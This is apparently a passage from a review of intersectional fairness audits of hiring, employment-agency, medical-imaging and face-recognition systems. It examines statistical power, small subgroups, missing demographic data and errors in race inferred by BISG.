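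The published totals imply that the test for Black women had less power than the test for Black applicants of both sexes. The 56 positions with adverse impact on Black women received an average of 532 applications from them, while the other positions tested received at most 63 on average. With 63 applicants compared against a very large group selected at a rate of 58%, an auditor has 80% power to detect a drop to about 40%, an impact ratio of 0.70, before any correction for multiple testing. For Black applicants of both sexes, the corresponding average is 166, enough to detect a drop to 47%, a ratio of 0.81. The test for Black women could therefore miss many positions that breach the four-fifths rule, so the 8.5% is better read as the share of positions with detectable disparities than as the share that disadvantage Black women.

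The share of applications, however, rises from 26% for all Black applicants to 44% for Black women. This is probably because very large positions have enough data for their results to stay significant after the split, and the higher reference rate pushes more of their ratios below 0.8. Some of the increase is therefore an effect of the method.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities by race and sex resemble those by race alone. The pooled rates support this. The models recommended 53.0% of Black women compared with 52.0% of Black men, and 51.9% of Asian women compared with 54.1% of Asian men. The sex difference is small in both racial groups, though it runs in opposite directions. For this tool, dividing the data by position revealed far more than dividing it by sex.

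### Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, a public agency whose staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. The records contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is close to parity. But among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a ratio the audit reports as 0.77.

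The ratios from the youngest age band to the oldest are 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77. Only the last stands out, although the audit describes the gap as widening with age. About 1,900 independent entries per cell would be enough to detect a gap as large as the oldest band's with 80% power. The cells probably held many more, but the audit does not give their sizes, and one candidate can appear in many entries, so the entries may not be independent.

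Candidates who appear more than once matter more in the smallest group, non-binary candidates. The agency shortlisted ten of the 285 entries for this group (3.5%), compared with 11.9% for men. If the entries were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 6%, and even the upper end would give an impact ratio of only about 0.53. If a few dozen people accounted for all 285 entries, the interval would be much wider. Galdón-Clavell treats this result as indicative only.

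The figures for candidates from outside the EU show why each rate needs its own denominator. The audit counts 242 candidates in this group but reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of the group's entries to employers. A nonzero rate that low requires at least about 1,300 entries, so 242 cannot be the denominator.

Pooling years, a common remedy for small cells, would also have been risky here because shortlisting rates changed over time. The gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the rates for both sexes fell. A five-year average would make the estimate for older women more precise, but the gap it measures may no longer exist.

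### When race or sex is missing

About 60% of the pymetrics applicants have no recorded race and 52% have no recorded sex. If these gaps were unrelated, only about 19% of applicants would have both recorded, so adding sex to an audit by race would discard about half of the usable records before dividing the rest into smaller subgroups.

It discarded almost none. The published percentages imply about 154,600 applications from Black applicants, of which about 153,000, or 99%, are also counted under women or men. This is probably because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect demographic data at all, so race and sex tend to be missing together. Data is therefore missing for whole employers, and an audit cannot detect bias at an employer that collected no demographic data, however many people applied there.

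In Barcelona, 24% of records lack gender and 14.5% lack country of origin. An audit that combines the two could use at least 61.5% of the records, if no record lacks both, and at most 76%, if every record without a country of origin also lacks gender. Adding more attributes can reduce this share but not increase it. The 24% may refer to candidates rather than entries, because the audit also counts over 240,000 entries each for men and women.

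Missing answers about race and sex can also bias the result. Suppose a company selects 50% of applicants in most groups but 40% of Black women, an impact ratio of 0.80. If half of the selected applicants report their race and sex but only 30% of the rejected ones do, the recorded rates will be 62.5% and 52.6%, and the ratio will be 0.84. More records with the same pattern would not correct this. The risk is lower at pymetrics, which asked for these details on a screen at the end of the games, probably before applicants knew the outcome.

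Bommasani and colleagues expect that missing data made them underestimate total adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of people affected, since they could not count anyone whose race was unknown, but the percentages could be too high or too low.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* tests how missing demographic labels affect audits by race, by sex and by both together. It compares labels missing at random with labels missing in a pattern, and recommends that auditors publish a baseline for how much their results vary by chance. Without this baseline, readers cannot tell whether a conclusion changed because of missing labels or by chance.

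### Race inferred from names and addresses

When race is missing, US auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area contains 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. A person with that surname in that area is three times as likely to be Black as white, so the formula gives a 75% probability that the person is Black. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, which fails if, for example, relatives live near one another.

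Some auditors turn these probabilities into labels. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability reaches 50%. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG labels are wrong for 15.1% of people in Florida voter records. The method often labels members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white, so its errors are not random.

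Errors in inferred race mix the groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If 20% of the people labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the observed rates will be 44% and 59%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The auditor needs nearly 80% more people to detect the smaller gap with the same power. A subgroup that was barely large enough with recorded race will therefore be too small with inferred race.

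This calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to approval. If the Black applicants mislabelled as white are mostly affluent and the lender approves most of them, the people still labelled Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole, and the observed gap can be too large. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage research in which inferred race exaggerated disparities and other lending research in which it understated them. *STRATA* cites a bias of up to 43% in a measured gap in small-business lending. Because the error can go in either direction, an auditor cannot simply scale the result up.

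*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses each person's racial probabilities instead of assigning them a label. Someone with a 75% probability of being Black has a weight of 0.75 in the estimate for Black people. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but errors in the probabilities still affect the result.

Combining attributes adds another source of error. If 80% of people labelled Black are Black and 95% of those labelled female are women, only about 76% of those labelled Black women will be Black women, assuming the errors are independent. BISG also uses six mutually exclusive categories, which cannot represent someone who belongs to two. Bommasani and colleagues did not have applicants' names and relied only on reported race, which seems better for comparing small cells.

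### Chest X-rays and intensive care

Medical audits can measure error rates as well as selection rates, because hospitals usually record a diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three large collections of X-rays and measured how often the models labelled ill patients as healthy, an error that could delay treatment. In a Boston hospital's collection, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, and highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

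The study omits groups of 15 or fewer and gives 95% intervals for the others. These intervals come from five training runs of the same model on the same test images, so they reflect random choices in training but not how much the result would change with other patients. In a group of 16 ill patients with an error rate of 30%, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, even if all five runs agree exactly.

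Race and insurance were also missing for about 100,000 images, because the hospital data included them only for patients admitted to intensive care. The comparisons by race therefore cover a sicker population than a screening tool would serve.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a newer kind of model that learns from X-rays and the accompanying reports. They used bootstrap intervals, which reflect the sampling of test cases. In the Boston collection, the rate at which the model missed illness differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. The two groups contained 25,350 and 29,209 images. Patients averaged nearly six images each, so the smaller group represents perhaps 4,400 women. Even if only a tenth of them counted towards the error rate, the margin of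 error would be below 5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

The paper's comparison with radiologists is much less certain for intersectional groups. It used 666 test images from a Stanford collection and found a larger gap between white men and Black women for the model than for the radiologists. If the test images have the same demographic mix as the full collection, only about 15 show Black women, and fewer of those show the disease in question. But the paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for one condition, which is too small for so few patients to produce. The test probably treated 1,000 bootstrap repetitions as independent observations, in which case more repetitions would make the p-value smaller without adding any patients.

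Other recent clinical audits divide patients differently. *Demographic subgroup-aware analysis of blood pressure predictive models* combines four racial groups, two sexes and five age bands into 40 cells. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* combines race, ethnicity and sex, and includes only groups that make up at least 0.1% of patients. This percentage minimum is as poor a guide to precision as the one in New York's rule.

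By contrast, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of deaths in intensive care, reports counts and intervals but only for single attributes. Its model's ranking of patients by risk scored 0.90 overall and 0.85 (interval 0.83 to 0.87) for those aged 80 or over, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test set had 9,806 patients, of whom 1,840 were at least 80 and 895 were Black. If age and race were unrelated and half of the patients were women, about 84 would be Black women aged 80 or over, and about 14 of them would have died, so a separate score for this subgroup would be very imprecise.

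### Face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms on photographs from official sources such as border crossings. Developers submit the algorithms for testing, so the results do not record real decisions. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains the results of database searches for eight combinations of sex and region of birth. The searches use about 858,000 photographs of 654,000 people, so sampling error is a much smaller problem than in most hiring audits.

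A false positive occurs when a search for someone who is not in the database returns another person. In NIST's example, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women, and about 19 times as common for West African women, as for Eastern European women.

These ratios partly reflect who is in the database. A search has more chances of a false match if the database contains more people who resemble the person in the photograph. This database holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches mostly involve people of the same sex and region, dividing each group's false match rate by its number of women reduces the factor for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the factor for West African women from 19 to about 50. So the algorithm may be almost equally bad at telling women apart within each of these two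 groups, even though the raw ratios differ tenfold. NIST warns that these rates do not carry over to other databases.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers the simpler task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Its table, last updated in March 2025, reports each algorithm's highest and lowest false match rates among 50 subgroups, formed by combining five regions, five age bands and two sexes. The table compares failures to match two photographs of the same person by region only.

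NIST merges countries, for example China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, to enlarge its groups for database searches. It also uses country of birth in place of ethnicity and avoids countries, such as the United States, with much recent migration from other continents. The results therefore do not directly describe Black American women, even though the table combines sex with country of birth.

### What records and constructed tests can each show

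Records show how many real people a disparity affects. In the pymetrics data, 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with an adverse impact on them. A résumé experiment could have found bias in a pymetrics model, but not that figure. Auditors can also use records to follow one person across employers. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Records can also reveal who is missing from a system. People aged 55 or over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but are absent from the agency's data. An impact ratio cannot detect that absence, and the audit could not tell whether it was due to exclusion or to how the data had been prepared.

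Records are much weaker evidence about causes than constructed tests, in which the auditor can hold qualifications fixed and change only the name. The Barcelona data do not include candidates' work experience or skills, so an auditor cannot use them to separate bias by the platform or staff from differences between candidates. Bommasani and colleagues likewise had no independent measure of applicants' ability.

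A constructed test also has known correct answers, which everyday records may lack. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes a laboratory test of the face search that British police run about 25,000 times a month. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports false positive rates, at a lower-accuracy setting, of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, with particularly high rates for Black women. Police records alone could not yield these rates, because officers often do not know whether the person they are searching for is in the database. But the test cannot measure how often false matches lead to wrongful investigations. The Home Office says that trained staff must check every match, but measuring how well these checks work would require records of what staff did next.

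The pymetrics study also suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Because the models always give the same score to the same game results, the researchers could study repeated rejection by scoring 939 real applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. They found that even the least successful applicant would have received 52 recommendations. An auditor could use the same method for small subgroups, testing a model on thousands of Black women already in the company's records instead of the few dozen who applied for one position. The estimate would be far more precise, but it would describe Black women in the database as a whole, who may differ from those who wanted that job.
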